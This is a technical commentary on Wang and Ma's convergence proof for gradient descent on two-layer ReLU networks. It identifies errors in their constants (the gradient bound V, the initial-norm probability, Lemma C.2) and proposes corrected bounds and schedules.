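Wang and Ma describe part (ii) as a small addition to part (i), remarking that it holds with μ₀ = 1 whenever the data contain a mirrored pair, an example (x_0, y_0) together with (−x_0, −y_0). The conference version of their paper contains the same remark. The third row of the table is a counterexample. Its inputs include the pair e_1 and −e_1, but both are orthogonal to the input e_2. A neuron whose second coordinate starts negative is inactive on e_2, and no other example changes that coordinate.

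A mirrored pair guarantees that almost every neuron is active on one of its members. Under part (i), either member pushes b · x_i in the right direction with strength |x_i · x_0|. One pair is therefore enough if x_0 has a nonzero inner product with every input, and the constant is then the smallest value of |x_i · x_0|. A single pair gives μ₀ = 1 only if every input equals x_0 or −x_0. In the signed-basis data, inputs on different axes are orthogonal, so each example needs its own mirror image. If −e_1 were removed, the neurons that start out inactive on e_1 could not become active on it.

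Part (ii) can also hold without a mirrored pair, as in the fourth row. The four inputs surround the origin, with no gap between neighbours wider than 140 degrees, so every neuron is active on at least one of them. The z_i point at 0, 60, 20 and 40 degrees. No two are more than 60 degrees apart, so every push has a strength of at least cos 60°, or 0.5.

For reversed images, part (ii) holds only if no linear classifier without a constant term can separate the original classes. A neuron is inactive on all the reversed images if its weights have a negative inner product with every original image of the first class and a positive one with every original image of the second. Such weights exist exactly when such a classifier does. In their experiments on early training, Wang and Ma used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 pixel values. Images in such a sample are normally linearly independent,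 in which case a linear classifier can fit any labels and part (ii) fails.

This failure may do little harm. If all the z_i have strictly positive inner products with one another, as in the last row of the table, only a neuron that is inactive on every example can violate part (ii), and deleting such a neuron would not change training. The weight vectors of these neurons form what Min and colleagues call the dead region. In the last row, this region is a 10-degree wedge that contains about 1 neuron in 36.

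### How many neurons of each sign

The conditions on the width m ensure that each class has enough neurons to fit it. After the first step sorts the neurons, the number that can fit an example equals the number of output weights with the right sign, which is the same for every example in a class.

Let M₊ be the number of positive output weights. Each sign is an independent fair coin toss, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the average of such tosses strays from its mean:

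P(|M₊/m − 1/2| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, each sign accounts for at least a fraction 1/2 − √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) of the neurons. This bound does not depend on the number of examples, because the same count applies to every example.

Wang and Ma instead take each pair of examples in a class and divide the neurons with the right sign into four groups, according to which of the two examples activate them at the start. They apply Hoeffding's inequality to these groups so that the bounds hold for all pairs at once, then add up the four possible errors. The resulting fraction is 1/2 − √(8 log(n²/δ)/m), and the constant V in the convergence rate is proportional to it. The table compares the two fractions for n = 32 and δ = 0.01.

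| Width m | Wang and Ma's fraction | Fraction from counting signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | negative | 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Their fraction is positive only if m exceeds 32 log(n²/δ), which means at least 370 neurons here and 1,032 for a million examples. Counting signs gives a positive fraction with 11 or more neurons, whatever the number of examples. The theorem could therefore require m to be of order log(1/δ) instead of log(n/δ).

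Wang and Ma's count also contains an error, though it does not affect Theorem 5.2. If θ is the angle between x_i and x_j, a neuron has the right sign and is active on both examples with probability (π − θ)/(4π), and it has the right sign and is inactive on both with the same probability. Lemma C.2 also assigns this probability to each of the two mixed groups, but the correct value for those is θ/(4π). The four correct values add up to 1/2, while theirs add up to 1 − θ/π. For an example paired with itself, θ is zero, and the lemma would imply that every neuron has the right sign. In the proof of Theorem 5.2, Wang and Ma replace 1 − θ/π with its smallest value within a class, 1/2, which gives a correct bound. In their theorem for squared error, they keep the larger expression, which overstates the main term of the gradient bound by up to a factor of two.

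The remaining risk is that all the output weights have the same sign, which happens with probability 2^(1−m). If all are positive, the first step makes every neuron inactive on every negative example. The output on those examples then stays zero, and the logistic loss cannot fall below (log 2)/2, or about 0.35. Giving each sign to exactly half of the neurons, instead of choosing each neuron's sign independently at random, would remove this risk. Under part (ii), two neurons would then be enough for the sorting argument, and the required number of neurons would no longer depend on δ.

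### The count without part (ii)

Wang and Ma call part (ii) a technical assumption and a limitation of their theory, and hope to relax it. Part (i) alone sorts most of the neurons, because only the true-dead neurons need another example to move them. Without part (ii), some of these may stay inactive, and in the worst case about 1/4 of the neurons can fit a given example instead of 1/2.

The middle phase of Theorem 5.2 seems to survive this loss with a smaller V. After the first step, every neuron that is active on an example still has an output weight with the sign of its label, so no margin shrinks. A neuron may now become active on an example of its own class later in training, and the loss has a kink at that point. We can handle this by comparing the network with a copy in which that neuron stays inactive on the example for the rest of the step. The copy's loss is smooth along the step,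 and the true loss at the end is no higher than the copy's, because the extra active neuron can only raise the margin. The last phase, which relies on Lyu and Li's theorem, would need a separate check.

Without part (ii), the required width depends on the number of examples. On orthonormal data, each example needs at least one neuron that has the right sign and is active on it from the start. A neuron meets both conditions for a given example with probability 1/4, so the probability that none of m neurons does is (3/4)^m. With 1,000 examples and 20 neurons, the expected number of examples without a suitable neuron is 1,000 × (3/4)^20, or about 3.2. After the first step, the output on each of these examples stays at zero and the loss stays at log 2. A width of order log(n/δ) makes such examples unlikely, and no smaller order is enough on these data. This matches the condition in the theorem,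 although part (ii) makes it unnecessary there.

### How long the initial weights are

By Lemma C.3, every initial input weight vector b_k(0) has length at most 2κ/√m, except with probability 2me^(−2d). Wang and Ma use this bound to show that the first outputs are near zero, that the output weights keep their signs, and that the first step of gradient descent can change the sign of b_k · x_i.

Both versions of the paper give this probability, and the error in it affects every d of 3 or more. Since each coordinate of b_k(0) has variance κ²/(md), the squared length is κ²/(md) times a sum of d squared standard normal variables. Such a sum has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The length exceeds 2κ/√m when the sum exceeds 4d, four times its mean. For d = 3 the exact probability of this is 0.0074, while 2e^(−6) is 0.0050. The corrected rate of about e^(−0.8d) per neuron comes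 from the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the tails of a distribution:

P(sum ≥ 4d) ≤ (4e^(−3))^(d/2) ≈ e^(−0.81d).

Adding up the failure probabilities of the m neurons (a union bound) gives m·e^(−0.81d). The three values for 2,000 neurons in 16 dimensions are as follows.

| Method | Probability that some initial vector is too long |
|---|---|
| Wang and Ma's formula, 2me^(−2d) | 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
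| Exact chi-squared tail, times m | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chernoff bound, me^(−0.81d) | 4.9 × 10⁻³ |

The formula gives a value that is too small by a factor of about four million. The true risk is still low, but the corrected bound changes how large the dimension must be for a given width. The Chernoff bound stays below δ₁ only if d is at least log(m/δ₁)/0.81, which means at least 16 dimensions for 2,000 neurons and δ₁ = 0.01. In two dimensions, Wang and Ma's own formula gives 73 for a probability at this width, so the theorem guarantees nothing there.

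This dependence on the dimension is avoidable. The three uses of Lemma C.3 involve only the inner products b_k(0) · x_i, each of which is a single normal variable with standard deviation at most κ/√(md). A union bound over all mn of them shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ₁,

|b_k(0) · x_i| ≤ κ √(2 log(2mn/δ₁)/(md)) for every k and i.

If we use this in place of 2κ/√m, the condition for the first step to sort every neuron becomes

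κ < (η₀ q μ₀/n) √(d/(2 log(2mn/δ₁))),

where q is again the smallest slope of the loss at the start. The dimension can now be as low as 1, and the price is a κ that shrinks like one over the square root of log(mn/δ₁). For example, with m = 2,000, n = 32 and δ₁ = 0.001, the square root is 0.23 in two dimensions. The previous condition had 1/2 in its place, so κ has to be less than half as large as before. In 16 dimensions the square root is 0.65, which permits a κ about 30% larger than before, because a long random vector rarely points along any particular input.

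The factor 1/n in the limit on κ allows for the case where only one example pushes a neuron across zero. This happens in the signed-basis data, where the mirror image of x_i is the only other input not orthogonal to it. Under the stricter condition of Min and colleagues, every active example pushes in the right direction. A neuron active on half of the examples then receives a push about n/2 times as strong as one example could give, so for most neurons κ would not need to shrink with n.

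Any positive κ below the upper limit works. κ cannot be zero because Wang and Ma set the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, so with b_k = 0 for every neuron the whole gradient vanishes and training never starts. Making κ smaller does not slow training, because b_k(0) affects the first update almost entirely by determining the examples on which the neuron is active, and rescaling b_k(0) does not change that set.

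The table below lists the conditions. The third column describes what happens when one of them fails and the others hold.

| Condition | Where the proof uses it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner products have the right signs: part (i) | Fixes the direction of every change in b_k · x_i, at every step (Lemmas C.5 and C.6) | Examples can push neurons the wrong way, and sorted neurons can switch back |
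| Inactive neurons have an active example to push them: part (ii), for almost every v | Activates the true-dead neurons in the first step (Lemma C.5) | Some true-dead neurons stay inactive, and the width must grow like log n |
| κ at most of order η₀μ₀/n | Lets the first step outweigh the initial weights (Lemmas C.4 and C.5) | Sorting can take many steps, and an output weight may change sign before it ends |
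| m of order log(n/δ), or log(1/δ) when counting signs | Gives each class a share of the neurons close to 1/2 (Lemmas C.2 and C.9) | V may be zero or negative; if one sign is missing altogether, the logistic loss stays above 0.35 |
| d of order log m, implied by the failure probability | Bounds the length of every initial vector (Lemma C.3) | Nothing, if κ is smaller by a factor of order √(log(mn/δ₁)) |

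## Why the gradient cannot vanish before the loss does

After the first step has sorted the neurons, no margin shrinks and the training loss never rises. This alone does not bring the loss to zero. The gradient could fade while the loss is still high, and training would then level off. Lemma C.10 of Wang and Ma excludes this by showing that at every step t ≥ 1,

‖∇L(θ(t))‖² ≥ V L(θ(t))²,

where V is a positive constant that does not change during training. The inequality is correct in form, but the formula that Wang and Ma print for V is too large for some data sets, including the signed-basis data.

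### The gradient as a sum over pairs of examples

The gradient of the training loss is a weighted sum with one term per example:

∇L = −(1/n) Σ_i q_i y_i ∇f(x_i).

Here q_i = |ℓ′(y_i f(x_i))| is the steepness of the loss at example i, and ∇f(x_i) is the vector of slopes of the output f(x_i) in all m(d + 1) weights. The squared length of this sum is a double sum over pairs of examples:

‖∇L‖² = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j q_i q_j y_i y_j G_ij, with G_ij = ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j).

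The entry G_ij of the n by n Gram matrix G is large when the weight changes that raise the output on x_j also raise the output on x_i.

The gradient can vanish at a positive loss if the contributions of different examples cancel. With squared error, this is hard to rule out because the error f(x_i) − y_i, which replaces −q_i y_i, can have either sign within a class. Some terms of the double sum can then be negative even when every entry of G is positive. Proofs for very wide networks therefore require a version of G averaged over random weights to be positive definite, as *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) explains. With an exponential-type loss, every q_i is non-negative, so no cancellation occurs if y_i y_j G_ij is at least zero for every pair, which the sorting of the neurons guarantees.

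### One block for each class

The slope of f(x_i) in the output weight a_k is max(0, b_k · x_i). Its slope in the input weights b_k is a_k x_i if the neuron is active on x_i, and zero otherwise. Hence

G_ij = Σ_k [ (b_k · x_i)(b_k · x_j) + a_k² (x_i · x_j) ], where k runs over the neurons active on both x_i and x_j.

After the first step, each neuron is active only on the class that matches the sign of its output weight. No neuron is active on examples of both classes, so G_ij = 0 whenever the labels differ. If we list the positive examples first, G consists of one block for each class, with zeros elsewhere.

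Within a class, the sum runs over every neuron of the matching sign, because all of them are active on all the examples. Both products in the bracket are then at least zero. Lemma C.9 discards the product that contains the input weights and keeps the other, since the output weights have a known minimum size. They start at ±1/√m, lose at most a fraction 2η₀²/n in the first step and never shrink again, which keeps a_k² above 1/(2m). Let p be the fraction of neurons that Wang and Ma guarantee for each sign, 1/2 − √(8 log(n²/δ)/m). Then for any two examples of the same class,

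G_ij ≥ (p/2) x_i · x_j.

On the signed-basis data with d = 16 and η₀ = 0.35, if half of the output weights are positive, the diagonal entries of G are about 0.5 after the first step. The entries for two different examples of the same class are about 0.000015, because their inputs are orthogonal and the input weights are still tiny. For a very wide network, Lemma C.9 guarantees 0.25 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere.

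### From the matrix to the constant V

The gradient formula contains the slopes q_i, while the inequality involves the losses ℓ_i = ℓ(y_i f(x_i)). The definition of an exponential-type loss gives q_i ≥ g_a ℓ_i, but only on correctly classified examples. By Lemma C.7, every example is correctly classified from step 1 onwards.

With g_a = 1/2, as for the logistic loss, the bounds on q_i and G_ij combine to give

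‖∇L‖² ≥ (p/(8n²)) ( ‖Σ₊ ℓ_i x_i‖² + ‖Σ₋ ℓ_i x_i‖² ),

where Σ₊ runs over the positive examples and Σ₋ over the negative ones. It remains to compare the two squared lengths with L².

Suppose that every input has length 1, and let γ be the smallest inner product between two inputs of the same class. When we expand the squared lengths, each example contributes ℓ_i² and each pair of different examples in a class contributes at least γ ℓ_i ℓ_j. The total is therefore at least

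(1 − γ) Σ_i ℓ_i² + γ (S₊² + S₋²),

where S₊ and S₋ are the sums of the losses in the two classes. These sums add up to nL. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ_i ℓ_i² is at least nL² and S₊² + S₋² is at least n²L²/2. Inserting both bounds gives

V = (p/16) ( 2/n + (n − 2)γ/n ).

If all the examples in a class are orthogonal, γ is zero and V = p/(8n). If γ is positive, V stays above a fixed level as n grows, because the examples in a class then push the weights in partly the same direction.

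In the formula, the term 2/n becomes 2ρ/n for inputs shorter than 1, where ρ is the smallest squared length of any input. For other exponential-type losses, the factor 1/16 becomes g_a²/4. Wang and Ma's definition of V omits g_a, so it makes V too large when g_a is below 1/2.

### What the inequality rules out

An exponential-type loss is positive at every finite margin, so V L² is positive at every step and the gradient is never zero. The path therefore contains no spurious local minima or saddle points. The proof uses only the sorting and a minimum size for the output weights, so there are no such points at any weights with these two properties. Wang and Ma describe training as entering a "good region" after the first step, where these points do not occur.

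Bad stationary points exist outside this region. At the saddle where all the weights are zero, the Gram matrix is also zero. Near that saddle the output weights are small, and the lower bound on G_ij shrinks with their squares. If both layers started at a small scale ε, the initial value of V would be of order ε². In Wang and Ma's theorem only the input weights start small, so V does not depend on κ.

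The inequality also rules out a case where training fails without reaching a stationary point. If all the output weights start positive, the negative examples have no active neurons after the first step, and their block of the Gram matrix is zero. The positive examples still contribute to the gradient, so it is never exactly zero. But it tends to zero as the network fits them, while the logistic loss stays above (log 2)/2. This cannot happen if V is positive, because the gradient must then have length at least 0.1√V while the loss is above 0.1.

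Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Fast Convergence in Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks with Separable Data*, call a loss with this property "self-lower bounded". They compare the property with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a standard tool for proving convergence without convexity. That condition requires the squared gradient to be at least a constant times the loss minus its minimum. When the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz bound on the squared gradient falls by a factor of 100, while the bound V L² falls by a factor of 10,000. The weaker bound suits exponential-type losses, whose slopes shrink in proportion to the loss.

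Wang and Ma emphasise that their bound covers all of training after the first step, whereas earlier bounds, such as Lyu and Li's, apply only once the loss is below about 1/n.

### The error in the printed constant

The formula printed by Wang and Ma contains a second expression, and V uses whichever is larger:

V = (p/16) max{ 2/n + (n − 2)γ/n, λ }.

To define λ, take the matrix of inner products between the inputs of one class and find its smallest eigenvalue. Then λ is the smaller of the values for the two classes. By the definition of an eigenvalue,

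‖Σ₊ ℓ_i x_i‖² ≥ λ Σ₊ ℓ_i².

The proof of Lemma C.10 instead has λ (Σ₊ ℓ_i)² on the right-hand side. This replaces a sum of squares with the square of a sum, which is larger when the terms are positive, so the step does not give a valid lower bound. With 16 equal losses ℓ, the sum of squares is 16ℓ² and the square of the sum is 256ℓ². Wang and Ma give the same formula for V in the conference version.

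The signed-basis data show that the resulting inequality can be false. With n = 32, γ is 0 because inputs of the same class are orthogonal, and λ is 1. In the limit of large width p is 1/2, so the printed V is 1/32. The actual ratio after the first step is easy to calculate. All margins are about 0.0027, so every q_i is about 0.4993 and the loss is 0.6918. The 32 diagonal entries of G are about 0.5 and the others are negligible, which gives

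‖∇L‖² ≈ (1/32²) × 32 × 0.4993² × 0.5 ≈ 0.0039.

Dividing by L² ≈ 0.479 gives a ratio of 0.0081, about a quarter of what the printed V requires.

| Signed-basis data, n = 32, large width | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual ‖∇L‖²/L² after the first step | 0.0081 |
| V as printed | 1/32 ≈ 0.0313 |
| V after correction | 1/512 ≈ 0.0020 |
| Corrected V with sharper constants | 0.0080 |

The actual ratio depends very little on the width, because the squares of the output weights always add up to about 1. At a finite width the printed V is smaller, since p is below 1/2. With δ = 0.01, V exceeds the actual ratio once the network has more than about 700 neurons.

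Since Σ_i ℓ_i² is at least nL², the eigenvalue argument gives 2λ/n in place of λ. For inputs of length 1, λ is at most 1, because the eigenvalues of each class's matrix average 1. The corrected expression is therefore at most 2/n, and we can drop it. This leaves the formula derived above from γ, which gives 1/512 on these data.

The last row of the table shows that the corrected argument is loose mainly because of its rounded constants. For correctly classified examples, the slope of the logistic loss is at least 1/(2 log 2), or 0.721, times the loss, so g_a could be 0.721 instead of 1/2. The output weights also shrink by less than 1% in the first step, whereas Lemma C.9 allows their squares to halve. Using the accurate values raises V from 0.0020 to 0.0080, almost the actual ratio.

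The error affects only some data sets. The printed V is correct if a class has more than d examples, because the inputs in that class are then linearly dependent and λ is zero. It is also correct if γ is at least 1/2, because λ cannot exceed 1 − γ, so the expression with γ is the larger one. Otherwise, the printed V is too large by at most a factor of n/2, which occurs when the inputs within each class are orthonormal, as in the signed-basis data.

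Theorem 5.2 still holds with the corrected V, because the later steps of its proof use only the fact that V is positive. But the guaranteed rate is slower. On the signed-basis data with n = 32, the middle-phase exponent Vc/2 shrinks by a factor of 16. Wang and Ma use the same V in a companion theorem for training only the input weights, so the correction applies there too.

### A constant based on the margin of each class

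The corrected V can shrink like 1/n. On the signed-basis data, the actual ratio after the first step also shrinks like 1/n, and is about 0.26/n. On many other data sets the formula is too pessimistic because γ depends on a single pair of examples, so one orthogonal pair in a class makes γ zero even if all the other inputs point in similar directions.

Taheri and Thrampoulidis obtain their constant from the margin of a linear classifier instead. Their network has fixed output weights of size at most 1/m and a smooth activation function whose slope always exceeds some α > 0. If a linear classifier of length 1 separates the data with margin γ, they prove that ‖∇L‖ ≥ (αγ/√m) L for the exponential loss at every setting of the weights. The proof needs no sorting because the slope of each neuron is never zero. For the plain ReLU, α is zero and the bound reduces to ‖∇L‖ ≥ 0. Sorting makes a positive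 bound possible for the ReLU, because every neuron of the right sign then has slope 1 on every example of its class.

We can therefore use the same idea in Wang and Ma's setting. Let γ₊ be the largest number such that some vector u of length 1 satisfies u · x_i ≥ γ₊ for every positive example, and define γ₋ in the same way for the negative ones. Taking the inner product with u shows that

‖Σ₊ ℓ_i x_i‖ ≥ u · Σ₊ ℓ_i x_i ≥ γ₊ S₊.

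With the matching bound for the negative class, and S₊² + S₋² ≥ n²L²/2 as before, this gives

V = (p/16) min(γ₊², γ₋²).

For inputs of length 1, this is never smaller than the corrected V, because γ₊ equals the length of the shortest weighted average of the positive inputs, and the earlier calculation with γ gives a lower bound on the square of that length. On the signed-basis data, the best u has all coordinates equal to 1/4, so γ₊² is 1/16 and V is again 1/512.

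The two formulas differ widely on other data. Suppose 500 positive inputs are evenly spaced on a quarter circle, from 0 to 90 degrees, and the negative inputs are their mirror images. The first and last positive inputs are orthogonal, so γ is zero and the corrected V is 1/16,000 for a very wide network. The direction at 45 degrees has an inner product of at least 0.707 with every positive input, so γ₊² is 1/2 and the margin formula gives V = 1/64, regardless of the number of inputs.

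More generally, the shortest weighted average needs at most d of the inputs. These inputs have non-negative inner products with each other, so if they have length 1, the average's squared length is at least the sum of the squared weights, which is at least 1/d. V is then at least p/(16d), whatever the number of examples. V can shrink like 1/n only if the dimension grows with n, as it does for the signed-basis data.

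The two class margins also affect where training ends. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* that, under gradient flow from small initial weights, each class's share of the squared output weights tends to a value inversely proportional to its margin. A class with half the other's margin ends up with twice the other's share. In the gradient bound, the smaller margin determines V.

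Another lemma of Taheri and Thrampoulidis covers the plain ReLU, but it requires that the network already separates the data, and its constant comes from the network's own margin. The resulting bound is very weak early in training. When both layers change, the inner product of θ with ∇f(x_i) is 2f(x_i). After the first step on the signed-basis data, margins of 0.0027 and a weight vector of length about 1 therefore guarantee a ratio ‖∇L‖²/L² of only about 0.000015. The bound based on sorting is over 100 times larger because it uses the output weights, which already have their full size.

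Any fixed V also doesn't account for the growth of the weights. As the input weights grow, the product (b_k · x_i)(b_k · x_j) that Lemma C.9 discards adds to every entry within a block, including those for orthogonal inputs. The table gives the actual ratio on the signed-basis data in the limit of many neurons and, after the first step, small step sizes. In this limit, the sum of the squared output weights minus the sum of the squared input weights stays constant, so the loss determines the size of the weights in both layers.

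| Training loss | ‖∇L‖²/L² |
|---|---|
| 0.692 | 0.0081 |
| 0.5 | 0.068 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 1.14 |

The ratio passes the printed value of 1/32 when the loss reaches about 0.59, and is about 140 times its initial value when the loss reaches 0.01. The small value of V on these data therefore comes from the start of training, when the input weights are tiny and the network learns each example almost independently of the others.

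## How the weights grow and how the polynomial rate follows

The gradient lower bound ‖∇L‖² ≥ V L² guarantees a minimum steepness of the loss at the current weights. Each training step covers a finite distance, and the gradient changes along the way, so a convergence proof also needs an upper limit on how quickly the gradient can change. In a two-layer network this limit grows with the weights, which must grow without bound for the loss to converge to zero. The rate in Theorem 5.2 is polynomial because of how Wang and Ma account for this growth.

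### Upper bounds on the gradient and the curvature

Lemma C.12 bounds the gradient by the length of the weight vector times the loss:

‖∇L(θ)‖ ≤ ‖θ‖ L(θ).

Because inputs have length at most 1, the derivative of f(x_i) with respect to a_k has absolute value at most ‖b_k‖, and its gradient with respect to b_k has length at most |a_k|. The full gradient of f(x_i) with respect to θ therefore has length at most ‖θ‖. The gradient of the loss averages these gradients over the examples with weights q_i, and for the exponential and logistic losses q_i is at most the loss ℓ_i.

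Lemma C.14 does the same for the curvature, meaning the largest second derivative of the loss, in absolute value, along any direction of unit length:

‖∇²L(θ)‖ ≤ (‖θ‖² + 1) L(θ).

The ‖θ‖² term comes from the second derivative of the loss function, which is at most ℓ_i and multiplies the squared slope of the output. The 1 comes from the second derivatives of the network's output. While a neuron stays active on x_i, its contribution a_k (b_k · x_i) is linear in a_k and in b_k, so only the mixed second derivatives are nonzero. They equal the coordinates of x_i and add at most ℓ_i to the curvature.

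A small example shows why the weights have to appear in these bounds. Take one neuron and one positive example x of length 1, with b pointing along x and a margin a(b · x) of 1. The logistic loss is then 0.313 for any a and b · x whose product is 1. With a = 1 and b · x = 1, the curvature is 0.27. With a = 10 and b · x = 0.1, the gradient is seven times as long and the curvature is 19.7. *Gradient Descent as a Perceptron Algorithm* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for a logistic loss whose margin is a quadratic function of the weights. In an unbounded region, the loss stays between 1/20 and 5 while the gradient grows in proportion to the weight norm and the curvature in proportion to the square of that norm.

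Logistic regression has no such factor, because its output is linear in the weights. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (2026) bounds the gradient by M L and the curvature by M² L, where M depends only on the data. A learning rate of c/L therefore works at every stage of training if c is small enough. In the two-layer network, the corresponding learning rate is c/(‖θ‖²L), which for a given L shrinks as the weights grow.

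### How long a step the proof allows

The link between slope, curvature and progress is a standard inequality, which Wang and Ma prove as Lemma A.12:

L(θ(t+1)) ≤ L(θ(t)) − η_t (1 − η_t H_t/2) ‖∇L(θ(t))‖².

H_t is the largest curvature on the line segment from θ(t) to θ(t+1). If the slope stayed constant, the step would lower the loss by η_t‖∇L‖². The correction accounts for the change in slope, which is at most H_t times the distance covered. If η_t H_t is at most 1, the step lowers the loss by at least η_t‖∇L‖²/2.

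The inequality applies from step 1 onwards, because the loss is smooth along every step once the neurons are sorted.

H_t depends on points that training has not yet reached, so Lemma C.15 has to bound both the weights and the loss along the segment. The loss there never exceeds its starting value, because every point on the segment is the result of a shorter step in the same direction, and after the sorting no step of any length reduces a margin. Wang and Ma show only that the loss never exceeds twice its starting value, so their factor of 2 is unnecessary. They also replace ‖θ‖² + 1 with three times their bound on ‖θ‖². Together, these two bounds introduce a factor of 6 into the final condition on c.

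### Why the learning rate contains 1/t

Suppose that we use the learning rate c/(‖θ‖²L). By Lemma C.12, the step then has length at most

(c/(‖θ‖²L)) × ‖θ‖L = c/‖θ‖.

The triangle inequality says that the new weight vector is no longer than the old one plus the step. Squaring gives

‖θ(t+1)‖² ≤ ‖θ(t)‖² + 2c + c²/‖θ(t)‖².

Each step adds a little over 2c to the bound, so after t steps the bound on ‖θ‖² is close to 2ct. This suggests replacing ‖θ‖² in the learning rate with a multiple of t, which leads to Wang and Ma's choice η_t = c/(tL).

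With this choice, a step has length at most (c/t)‖θ(t)‖, and the norm grows by at most a factor of 1 + c/t. Lemma C.13 shows by induction that, for c below 1/2,

‖θ(t)‖² ≤ ‖θ(1)‖² (1 + 2ct/(1 − 2c)).

The right-hand side is at most t‖θ(1)‖²/(1 − 2c). Multiplied by the loss, it controls the curvature, and the t cancels against the t in the learning rate. The condition η_t H_t ≤ 1 becomes 6c‖θ(1)‖²/(1 − 2c) ≤ 1, or

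c ≤ 1/(6‖θ(1)‖² + 2).

Wang and Ma then use 1 + 2η₀ as an upper bound for ‖θ(1)‖, which gives the limit on c in the theorem.

This last bound is loose. With the logistic loss and a small κ, the first step moves each b_k by at most about η₀/(2√m) and barely changes the output weights, so ‖θ(1)‖² is at most about 1 + η₀²/4, or 1.03 at the largest permitted η₀. At that η₀, the proof then allows c up to 0.122 instead of 0.051. Also removing the two roundings in Lemma C.15 and tracking the norm step by step would allow c up to about 0.35 on the signed-basis data.

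For other exponential-type losses, the curvature bound becomes (h‖θ‖² + g_b)L, which can require a smaller c. For e^(−5z), where g_b = 5 and h = 25, the proof needs a much smaller c than the theorem states. Wang and Ma write out the argument only for g_b = h = 1 and describe the other cases as similar.

Lemma C.13 is also far from tight. The norm grows by factors 1 + c, 1 + c/2, 1 + c/3 and so on, and their product is of order t^c, not √t. For c up to 1/8,

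‖θ(t)‖² ≤ 1.13 ‖θ(1)‖² t^(2c),

which is at most of order t^(1/4). With c = 0.05, Lemma C.13 lets ‖θ‖² grow by a factor of about 111,000 in a million steps, while the product allows a factor of 4.2. On the signed-basis data the actual factor is about 1.015. The linear growth that motivated the 1/t therefore cannot occur once the learning rate contains it, and the steps become much shorter than the curvature requires. After a million steps on these data, the curvature bound of Lemma C.14 would permit a learning rate of about 1/(2L), ten million times the one in the schedule.

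Keeping ‖θ‖² in the learning rate avoids part of this waste. If η_t = c/(‖θ(t)‖²L), then ‖θ(t)‖² grows no faster than about 2ct, so the sum of c/‖θ(t)‖² over the first t steps is at least (1/2) log t, up to a constant. The guaranteed exponent is then V/4, which does not depend on c, instead of Vc/2. For c = 0.05, this makes the exponent ten times larger.

Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, also choose the step size based on the weight norm and the loss, and then track how the norm grows. Their analysis covers networks of any depth with smooth activation functions. They make no assumption about the data that would bound the gradient from below, so they prove that the gradient becomes small at some point in training, but not that the loss does.

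### From one step to a power of t

The two halves of the proof now fit together. Since η_t H_t ≤ 1, each step lowers the loss by at least (η_t/2)‖∇L‖², and the gradient lower bound makes this at least (η_t/2) V L². Inserting η_t = c/(tL) gives

L(θ(t+1)) ≤ (1 − Vc/(2t)) L(θ(t)).

One factor of L cancels, so the guaranteed fraction of the loss removed at step t is Vc/(2t), whatever the loss is at that point. Multiplying these inequalities from step 1 to step t − 1, and using 1 − z ≤ e^(−z), gives

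L(θ(t)) ≤ L(θ(1)) exp(−(Vc/2)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t−1))).

The sum in the exponent is at least log t, and therefore

L(θ(t)) ≤ L(θ(1)) / t^(Vc/2).

The proof works because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, though very slowly. If the best available bound on ‖θ‖² were of order t^1.1, the matching learning rate would give the sum of 1/s^1.1, which converges to about 10.6, and the guaranteed upper bound on the loss would level off above zero. A linear bound on the squared norm is therefore close to the weakest this method can use.

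If training continues with the learning rate c/(tL), the bound holds for every t ≥ 1, so the loss tends to zero even without the last phase of the schedule, which only improves the rate. The failure probability does not grow with training time because only the initial weights are random.

The exponent Vc/2, however, is below 1/512 for every data set. V is below 1/32, because p is below 1/2 and the remaining factor in the formula for V is at most 1. The theorem also keeps c below 1/8. Even with an exponent of 1/512, the bound would take 2⁵¹² steps, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴, to halve.

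### The size of T₀

In the theorem, the schedule changes at T₀ = (n log 2)^(2/(Vc)), rounded up. For the signed-basis data with n = 32, n log 2 is 22.18. If η₀ = 0.35, the theorem permits c = 0.05. The exponent and T₀ then depend on V.

| Signed-basis data, n = 32, c = 0.05 | V | Exponent Vc/2 | Digits in T₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V as printed, very wide network | 1/32 | 1/1,280 | 1,723 |
| Corrected V, very wide network | 1/512 | 1/20,480 | 27,566 |
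| Corrected V, 2,000 neurons, δ = 0.01 | 0.0011 | about 1/35,900 | about 48,300 |
| Corrected V with sharper constants, very wide network | 0.0080 | 1/5,000 | about 6,700 |

The last column gives the number of digits in T₀, so in the first row T₀ is about 10^1,723 steps. The learning rate c/(‖θ‖²L), with the corrected V of 1/512, would raise the exponent to 1/2,048, but the number of steps before the switch would still have about 2,760 digits. T₀ is impractically large for every data set. Even in the most favourable case, with two examples, V close to 1/32 and c close to 1/8, it is about 10⁷².

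The formula for T₀ is slightly wrong for the logistic loss. The base of the power is n log 2 in the theorem, nℓ(0) in the appendix's restatement and nL(θ(1)) in the proof. Each choice guarantees a loss of about 1/n, but the result of Lyu and Li that Wang and Ma apply next requires a loss below ℓ(0)/n, which is 0.693/n for the logistic loss. Using n as the base corrects this, because every margin is positive after the first step, so L(θ(1)) is below ℓ(0) and dividing it by n gives a loss below ℓ(0)/n. On the signed-basis data with the corrected V, T₀ then has 30,826 digits instead of 27,566.

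Someone training a network would not need to wait for T₀ in any case. Lyu and Li's result requires only that the loss be below ℓ(0)/n. The training program already computes the loss to set the learning rate, so it could switch to the last phase as soon as the loss falls below this threshold.

### Actual speed under the same schedule

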